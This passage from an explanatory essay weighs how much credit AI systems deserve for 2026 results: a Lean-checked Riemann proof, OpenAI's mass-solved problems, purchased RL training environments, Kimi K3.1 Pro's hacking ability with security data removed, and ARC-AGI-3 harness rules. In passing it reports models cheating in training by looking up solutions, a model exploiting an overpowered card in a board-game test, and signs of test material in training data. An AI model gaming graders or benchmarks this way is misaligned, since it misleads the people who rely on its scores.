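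His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov's method, to November 16. The history of the proof therefore includes a rival company's AI result, as well as Stepanov's work and much other number theory. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge works at a company with enormous computing resources and hasn't disclosed how much of them he used. The amount of computing hardly affects the achievement, but it matters to mathematicians elsewhere who wonder whether they could do something similar.

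The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and people didn't have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic to accept it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers had built over years. The proof directly depends on no other library. Like the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, Mathlib was a large human input available to everyone.

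### How much the human partner mattered

Gary Marcus (2026), who had earlier criticised DeepMind's "blank slate" claims, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI couldn't have found it unaided. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide's expertise.

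The August attempt is weak evidence for this view. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis when it had encouragement but little mathematical direction, and it later did so with Alpöge's direction. But the later work could also draw on three more months of progress, including OpenAI's October result, so we can't attribute the whole difference to Alpöge. Marcus's claim that a person steered the proof is well supported, but his claim about what AI could not have done is less so.

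Credit for the proof can be described by who supplied which step. On Alpöge's account, he supplied the direction and Claude supplied much of the mathematics that made it work. Percentages don't make sense if neither partner would have succeeded alone, because removing either one would lose the whole proof, so each would seem to deserve 100% of the credit. They don't make sense for AlphaFold either, for the opposite reason. Two of its parts could stand in for each other, so both looked unimportant when removed one at a time.

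His account may be biased, though it isn't obvious in which direction. He works for the company that sells Claude, but he also had a strong personal interest in being the person who proved the Riemann hypothesis, and he played down his own part.

The choice of problem also affects how much we can learn about AI from the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, observes that one could explain earlier successes by saying that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation is much less plausible here because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance. Forecasters were also surprised, as the Metaculus forecast was still 2035 a week before the announcement.

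Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers this possible but says the ability may instead not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, leaving models that can solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The proof doesn't show which is right, because Lean reliably checks every attempt, much as the rules of Go determine who won, and most work has no comparable test.

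### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI, by contrast, released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines what the company disclosed. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372. (Other counts, some above 700, are of individual results or manuscripts.) About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. The company chose the problems in bulk, so nobody steered the overall effort towards one famous theorem.

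This result is more informative than most milestones because the number of problems attempted is known. The model made some progress on 9.3% of them and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but note that it is well below the 45% rate in an earlier announcement. Each result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each fully solved problem cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000. That is still little money for an open research problem, and far less than the swarms of 10,000 agents used for earlier results would have cost.

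The day after the release, before that analysis appeared, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had said almost nothing about its procedure, its training data or how often the model failed. He concluded that the system could be a real step towards general AI, or merely a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality. The success rate resolves part of this uncertainty. One model made progress in most broad areas of mathematics for a modest sum per problem, which is substantial generality within mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so a brute-force search for counterexamples can't explain most of the results.

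Marcus's complaint about the procedure still stands. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. For the others, an outsider can't tell whether a prompt only stated the problem or also contained a useful hint from an expert, the fifth change in Tao's list. If experts had to write such hints for each problem, solving the next one would cost much more than the computing bill.

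### Local smoothing and "raw research data"

The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, says that a wave can focus sharply at one instant but must be considerably more spread out on average over a period of time. OpenAI's models found a proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional Kakeya problem only the year before.

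OpenAI published the proof on October 26, along with a result in computer science and another in physics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as shepherds, each organising a group to understand a result. On this account, the model and the company produce the proof, and the academic community turns it into knowledge. This division of labour is almost the opposite of the one behind the Riemann proof, where most of the human expertise we know about came before the solution.

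The local smoothing result shows that OpenAI's system could take a central problem in analysis to a checked proof, but not that it did so without human input. The Lean version followed one day later, which shows how little work formalisation now adds. To compare the system's independence with Claude's, one would want the prompts, the number of failed attempts and the computing budget for this problem. The three-hour average from October 6 is a poor guide, because a company may spend far more on a problem this important.

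### What mathematicians object to

OpenAI's releases angered many mathematicians, whose objections are mostly about conduct and understanding. In August, Howlett reported accusations of misconduct over ten results the company had just published (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). In September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, critics accused it of bullying Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on a rival proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster credited the basic idea of their related work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for years.

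Partly to avoid such disputes, OpenAI consulted an advisory group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before the October 6 release. The group's first request was that companies stop testing their models on hard open problems. Сизов (2026) observes in the Ukrainian news report *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* that OpenAI described the release as such a test in its own announcement. But the company followed other recommendations, including quick publication. The group also wanted machine-checked versions of proofs that people don't understand, and 42% of the October 6 results came with a machine-checked proof.

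A deeper objection is that a proof nobody understands isn't worth much. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. This criticism is stronger here than it would be for AlphaFold, because mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and wanted a proof largely for the new ideas it would need. Kevin Buzzard, a leader in formal mathematics, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

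Still, "empty" is too strong. The proof settles a question that had been open for 167 years, along with the many results that mathematicians had shown to follow from it. Understanding may also come later. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had already made sense of an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and one of them called the implications "staggering". Tao, also quoted by McBurnett, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it and finding its "right proof". If they did, much of the credit for the Riemann hypothesis would go to people for work done after November 2026.

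### Whose name goes on the proof

The companies assign authorship differently. According to Quanta's column, OpenAI has signed its mathematical results only as "OpenAI" since May, and a spokesperson said one such paper came from "everyone at OpenAI". Google DeepMind still lists its researchers by name. Anthropic has listed its model as an author. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on the Riemann proof without mentioning Claude.

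Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which calls for authors to disclose their use of AI and states that credit and responsibility belong to people. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers pointed to a difficulty in the case of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The model used substantial mathematics created by people, but no person had found the solution, and Gowers thought no person should get the credit for it.

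David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta that authorship has traditionally combined having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and taking responsibility for mistakes. A language model can do only some of these. Knowing who had the ideas is the useful part for judging AI progress, and you can't tell that from a company's name on a paper.

Anthropic's August paper on the zeta function handled this better. It names Claude as the author and attributes the argument and its verification to the model. It states that Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the result, put it in context and took responsibility for communicating it. But "guided" could mean anything from typing "keep going" to giving a decisive mathematical hint. Publishing a log of the human messages would take almost no effort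 and would let readers judge how much of the direction came from people.

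## Language models and purpose-made training data

A log of the messages people sent to Claude would show how much they helped with the proof, but not how much expert help had already gone into Claude's training. Laboratories pay specialists to write problems and marking schemes for particular kinds of work, and train their language models on this material. Unlike Deep Blue, one language model can discuss chess, write software and fill in a spreadsheet without anyone writing rules for each. But some of the knowledge that programmers used to put into the program may have moved into the training.

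### What laboratories buy

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large general collection. In *mid-training*, it continues learning from more carefully chosen material. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that worked. This last stage needs *reinforcement learning environments*, which are simulated settings where a model can act and software scores the result.

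Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build these environments. One of their examples is a copy of the Airbnb website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom home for certain dates. Another is a copy of Excel, where it has to build a table of revenue by region. Training on such a task goes roughly like this:

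1. An expert writes the instruction and a way to grade the result. The grader can be a program that checks the answer, or another language model that follows the expert's grading guide.
2. The model attempts the task several times.
3. The grader gives each attempt a score.
4. Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

In simplified form, the signal for attempt $i$ is its score minus the average score:

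$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a training signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. Task builders therefore have to match the difficulty to the model, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. Builders also have to stop the model from cheating, for example by looking up the solution, which takes many rounds of checking.

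Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies. The largest known figure comes from The Information, which wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic had talked about putting more than $1 billion into environments over the next year. If Anthropic spent all of that on tasks at the usual prices, it could buy between 500,000 and 5 million.

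A grading guide, like Deep Blue's evaluation function, is an expert's description of a good result. But the guide isn't part of the finished system, and the model has to learn for itself how to get a good grade. One network can also learn from guides for accounting, programming and customer service, whereas Deep Blue's features were useful only for chess.

This later training matters a lot. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its improvements came from work done after the base model was trained. We can't tell from this how much came from purpose-made tasks and how much from additional computing. Still, general-purpose models have reduced the need for task-specific rules much more than the need for task-specific work.

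### Patel's argument

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a supply chain of companies that teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He thinks this work is a bad sign for anyone who expects human-level AI soon. People don't need special training for every program they might have to use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job too, "all this pre-baking" is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence isn't imminent.

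Some evidence suggests that models are poor at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July 2026, frontier models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert humans. By October, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score in more than half its attempts, but it was exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI banned after discovering this. Finding the card was clever play, though not necessarily the result of practice.

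Patel's two options leave out a third, in which a company that expects models to learn on the job in three years still makes money this year by selling one that can use Excel. Buying training environments is therefore compatible with quite short timelines if the purchase pays for itself quickly. A laboratory also needs to teach a skill only once, since every copy of the model then has it, while each human accountant has to learn accounting separately. A skill that would be far too expensive to teach one person this way may therefore be cheap per user.

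A stronger reply is that training on many tasks may produce abilities that nobody taught separately. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'". If so, a model should already have learned most of what its thousandth environment is meant to train. Patel's argument for credit depends heavily on whether this happens, which is an empirical question, because separately purchased skills would deserve much less credit for generality than skills that support one another.

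### Whether unrelated scores rise together

If abilities carry over, a model that improves at programming should also tend to improve in other areas, such as science. Benchmark scores fit this pattern. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

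Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the same pattern with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounts for about half the variation. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, so it behaves like a measure of general capability.

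The post gives two explanations for this. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so anything that improves it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and laboratories work on all of them. Both worlds produce nearly the same table of scores. (Psychologists have a similar difficulty with human intelligence tests, where correlated scores could come from one general capacity or from many overlapping ones.)

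Release dates make the contingent explanation easier to believe. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, which alone will produce high correlations across tasks, even if a different team was responsible for each improvement. These correlations therefore don't show that improving a model at one task improves it at others. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and says correlations are likely to be lower among models released close together.

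The second-largest component in the analysis gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates software, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, which matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on programming agents. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it suggests that a laboratory's choices affect which skills improve. Epoch AI considers the heavy spending on specialised data stronger evidence for the contingent world, where "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

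However, laboratories might also buy specialised data in the deep world, because it could be a good way to raise the general ability. The number of components is also weak evidence. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes another way to measure AI abilities, reports that different studies have found one, two or three underlying factors in language models. It attributes this to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. To find out whether training carries over, researchers have to train a model on one thing and test it on another.

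### Training on one domain and testing on another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with five simulated environments. Models shopped on a website (WebShop), answered questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafted items in a game (TextCraft), did household chores (ALFWorld) and moved around a grid (BabyAI). The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. These are the scores for the larger of their two models, which has 7 billion parameters:

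| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

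On average, training raised the score by about 41 points in the training environment and by about 3 points in the others. Of the 20 scores in other environments, 15 rose, but some fell sharply. Training in the grid world cut the shopping score by nearly two thirds. But skill carried over well within a single environment. Training only on the easier shopping tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

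These results seem to fit Patel's picture better than the idea of one general ability. But they come from small models trained in only one environment at a time, which is not how laboratories train their best models. Xi and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of environments gave consistently strong results across the set.

Mathematics is another good test because laboratories have trained models on so much of it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming,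 but not at everything else.

Cheng and colleagues suggest a mechanism. They think of a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes the choice. In an idealised version, where a valid strategy always gives the right answer, the chance of success on a new task becomes

$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured and valid})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{strategy is favoured})}$$

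Here a strategy is "favoured" if training rewarded it on similar problems, and "valid" if it works on the new task. Suppose a model tries algebra 50% of the time, checks cases one by one 30% of the time and draws a diagram 20% of the time, and its training rewards only the first two. Its chance of success then rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38, on a new task that requires checking cases, and falls from 0.20 to zero on one that requires a diagram.

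The same training can therefore help with one unfamiliar task and harm another, depending on which strategies they need and what the model tended to do beforehand. The researchers examined Qwen's answers to 240 questions and found that the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. But the trained model also used helpful strategies in new areas. On one programming question, all 16 answers from the original model compared every pair of items. After training on mathematics alone, 11 of 16 used binary search, a much faster method.

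Several other studies found that broader training carries over better:

- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The varied set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set contained.
- In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot reports that reinforcement learning on images as well as text also raised scores on text-only tests. Adding human-designed examples of visual reasoning at an earlier stage had made the model generalise worse.
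- Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, trained a model in a simulated customer-support company with 23 software tools. Its success rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

The customer-support result is the most relevant to office work, but its researchers work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. The outside benchmarks also involved tool use or customer service, so a fairly large gain isn't surprising. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that mid-training on selected data helped agents keep their existing skills during reinforcement learning, but made them worse in domains the data had left out.

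The studies support a modest version of the reply to Patel. Training carries over well to similar tasks, less reliably to distant ones, and better when it is varied. The people Barber and Denain interviewed seem to agree. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well as others. Laboratories are also now buying more office tasks, which they would hardly need if mathematics tasks were enough.

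### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data

Most of these experiments used small models. Moonshot provided a rare comparison at much larger scale in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Anyone can download and modify the model, so Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

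| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the hacking material | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept general programming tasks. Each test task gave the model some source code, a short hint and the finished program, and required it to take control of the program within three attempts.

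The score rose by 57.2 points from K3 to the full version of K3.1 Pro, and the version without the hacking material kept 47.7 of those points, or 83%. This would be surprising if models were good only at what laboratories deliberately teach them. But the size of the effect depends on how we measure it. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If we measure the scores in log odds, as statisticians often do near the top of a scale, about 73% of the improvement remained.

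Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro come close to a proper ablation, but K3 isn't a clean baseline. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made the new model by giving K3 substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". The rise from 33% to 81% is the combined effect of all this training, and some of those domains may have been much closer to hacking than others. For instance, finding a bug to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

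K3 had also already learned a good deal about hacking. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored it at 32% on a different exploitation test and ranked it above the best open model of the previous month. Filtering the new data couldn't remove what K3 had learned earlier. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but he also reports that its reinforcement learning included security tasks, so at least some of the relevant practice was deliberate.

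The general programming tasks may also have made up for the missing hacking material, much as AlphaFold's sequence databases could make up for one another. Removing the programming tasks and keeping the hacking material might also have lowered the score by only a few points. Moonshot ran the test itself and hasn't disclosed how much material it removed.

Outside testing confirms that the released model is still good at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model matched Anthropic's on three simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. So removing one field's purpose-made data left most of the ability in place, probably because closely related fields supplied it. The comparison doesn't show what would happen in a field without closely related ones.

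### Staff and spending behind frontier models

If AlphaGo should get less credit because it had 15 to 20 people and a large cluster, so should language models, whose builders have spent far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025. The $1 billion that Anthropic might spend on environments is small by comparison, but far more than was spent on any earlier milestone.

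Laboratories rarely say how many people worked on a particular model, so we have to estimate. If one laboratory spent $1 billion on writing and checking training tasks, the money would pay for 10 million hours of work at $100 an hour, or about 5,000 person-years. The true figure could be much lower, because some of the money would go to suppliers' profits and software. But even if only a fifth paid for labour, the work would take about 1,000 person-years, several times as much as the whole of Watson (60 to 80 person-years) or AlphaFold 2 (probably fewer than 140).

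How much that labour contributed is less clear. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* uses a standard economic formula for research output $Y$:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}$$

$K$ is the stock of computing, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $A$ covers everything else. Doubling the researchers multiplies output by $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, while doubling the computing multiplies it by only 1.15. Computing has still driven more of the growth because it doubles about every two years. Over ten years it grows 32-fold, which is enough to double output.

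With these weights, a large team should reduce our surprise at a success much more than a large computer should. But the 0.8 comes from payroll's share of spending in research organisations generally. If a laboratory spent $19 billion on computing and $5 billion on staff, its labour share would be only about 0.2, and doubling its staff would multiply output by about 1.16. The formula also describes total research output over decades, so it's a rough guide to a single model at best.

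Comparing total spending seems unfair, since Watson's builders wanted to win one quiz and OpenAI wants to sell a model that does almost any office work. Dividing by the number of tasks fixes this, but only if we can count them. If we spread the 5,000 person-years over 500 kinds of work, each gets 10 person-years, far fewer than Watson needed for *Jeopardy!*. If we count only 50 kinds, each gets 100, more than Watson needed. The $19 billion of computing would add $38 million to each kind of work in the first case and $380 million in the second.

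The adaptation cost, meaning what the next task costs, is a better measure of generality than an average that spreads past spending over everything the model can do. Suppose a laboratory wants its model to handle a new kind of office software. It buys a faithful copy of the software for $300,000 and 500 training tasks at $1,000 each, then spends $2,400 per task on computing, for a total of $2 million. That is much more than it costs to write the rules of a new board game for AlphaZero, but a small fraction of the $62 million or more that MD Anderson's Watson project cost without reaching patients.

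A user may not need purpose-made training data, because a general model can often attempt an unfamiliar task from a written instruction. This costs almost nothing, but the success rate may also be close to zero, and a high score could still depend on very similar tasks bought earlier for training. There are signs, for example, that models have trained on puzzles like those in Chollet's ARC tests. In Xi and colleagues' table, a model trained on shopping tasks could attempt household chores without further training, but it did them slightly worse than before it was trained on shopping. Scoring above 90 took practice in the household environment itself.

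## ARC-AGI-3: scoring a model with and without a harness

Laboratories can buy practice material for almost any task they expect their models to face. A test of how a model copes with the unexpected therefore needs tasks the laboratories couldn't have prepared for. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's ARC tests, tries to supply them with small puzzle games that have no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, released it in March 2026 and described its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best language model scored 0.5% at launch, and by November the best score was 100%.

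Much of that rise came from better models, but some came from changes to the harness. ARC Prize began with a rule against harnesses, and since September it has reported results for two.

### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from elsewhere would help as little as possible. They also judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs put together.

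ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test companies' models over the internet, and it keeps 55 more for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered including it only if at least two of them finished it.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For level $l$, let $h_l$ be the human baseline, which is about the median among the people who finished that level, and let $a_l$ be the system's number of actions. If the system completes the first $k$ of $L$ levels, its score for the game, in the form given in *Schema* (2026), is

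$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot \min\left(1.15,\ (h_l/a_l)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}$$

Later levels count for more, and a further cap stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and never finishes the last. It scores $(1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15$, or about 32%.

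Because of the squaring, a system can play fairly competently and still score low. A system that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would get 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

The score counts only actions in the game. A system can think for hours or write programs between moves without losing points, so the score measures how little trial and error a system needs and ignores how much computing it uses.

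### The launch rule against targeting

ARC Prize announced that its official leaderboard would try to "discount score increases that come from direct targeting of ARC-AGI-3". Its concern was *overfitting*, which means fitting a system so closely to known examples that its score stops predicting how it will do on others. It distinguished two forms:

- Task-specific overfitting relies on knowledge of particular games. In the extreme case, a harness simply replays a human player's recorded moves. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games this way.
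- Domain-specific overfitting prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many artificial look-alikes or by writing playing advice into its harness.

Secret test games prevent the replay trick, but developers can still study the public games and prepare for the format. ARC Prize therefore allowed no harness on the official leaderboard, following Chollet's older point about developers who solve a test on their program's behalf. No model got extra tools, and every model got the same short prompt telling it that it was playing a game and should try to win. Anyone with a harness could still list its score on a separate, self-reported community leaderboard.

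To support the ban, ARC Prize described an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that harness gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to games they haven't.

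The example doesn't really show this. The researchers worked from three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 was apparently new to them too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, however, describes TR87 as a known game. The two results do show that a harness can help enormously with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another.

The Duke team's overall score suggests that its harness carried over fairly well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 50.2% on the 25 public games, in an entry dated shortly before the launch. Even if the harness earned a perfect score on the three games the team had seen, its average on the other 22 must have been at least

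$$\frac{25 \times 50.2 - 3 \times 100}{22} \approx 43\%$$

The team reported this score itself. But models without a harness were scoring below 1% on the official test at the time, so a harness that people built around three games seems to have helped with many others. ARC Prize's other reason for the ban was better: a score with a hand-made harness partly reflects the work of the people who built it.

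### Targeting inside the model

A ban on harnesses can't stop developers from targeting a test during training. ARC Prize found a sign of such targeting when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. Yet in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in ARC's colour code.

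Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included a good deal of ARC material. We can't tell from this whether Google included it on purpose, since the public puzzles had been online since 2019. We also can't tell how much it raised the score. ARC Prize describes how a laboratory could deliberately train a model for the test. The model generates new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the laboratory trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, the model has been trained on puzzles close to nearly anything the test could contain, and it hardly needs to adapt to new ones.

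Training of this kind, like the purchased environments, can't be detected by examining the harness. ARC Prize's main defence in ARC-AGI-3 was to make the secret games different in kind from the public ones. For models that companies sell access to, ARC Prize also requires revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers can't specialise in one benchmark.

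### Pokémon and the missing memory

Scores stayed low through the spring, and the record was 1.5% around the beginning of June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize reworded its prompt around that time to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's new model.

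OpenAI found Sol's score puzzling because the same model had completed Pokémon FireRed, a long role-playing game, with a harness that gave it only pictures of the screen. Pokémon is a much weaker test of learning than ARC-AGI-3, since the web is full of walkthroughs and a model may know what to do before it starts. But the model still has to keep track of where the player is and what it has tried. If it could do this for an entire Pokémon game, it ought to have managed it in a small puzzle.

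When OpenAI reviewed Sol's attempts, it found that the official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 boards of 4,096 cells each. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so Sol could lose the record of how a level began before reaching the end of it.

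OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and *compaction* summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI published no separate scores for the two settings, so we don't know how much each contributed.

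The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. However, OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, while Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private ones. Sol's official score had been higher on the public games, so the comparison may favor Sol. At launch, ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but in its current policy it describes them as harder.

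Still, OpenAI's complaint about memory was fair. Human testers didn't have to forget their thoughts after every move, and ARC Prize's stated aim is to give people and machines the same test. The term "no harness" was also slightly misleading from the start, because some software has to pass the boards to the model and control how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize's software did this in a way that suited Sol badly.

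Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but he would allow general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

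### Harnesses that supply a strategy

Outside developers had meanwhile gone much further than retained reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness that makes a model investigate a game much as a physicist would:

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
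2. It writes the rules it suspects as a computer program.
3. It checks whether the program correctly reproduces the moves made so far.
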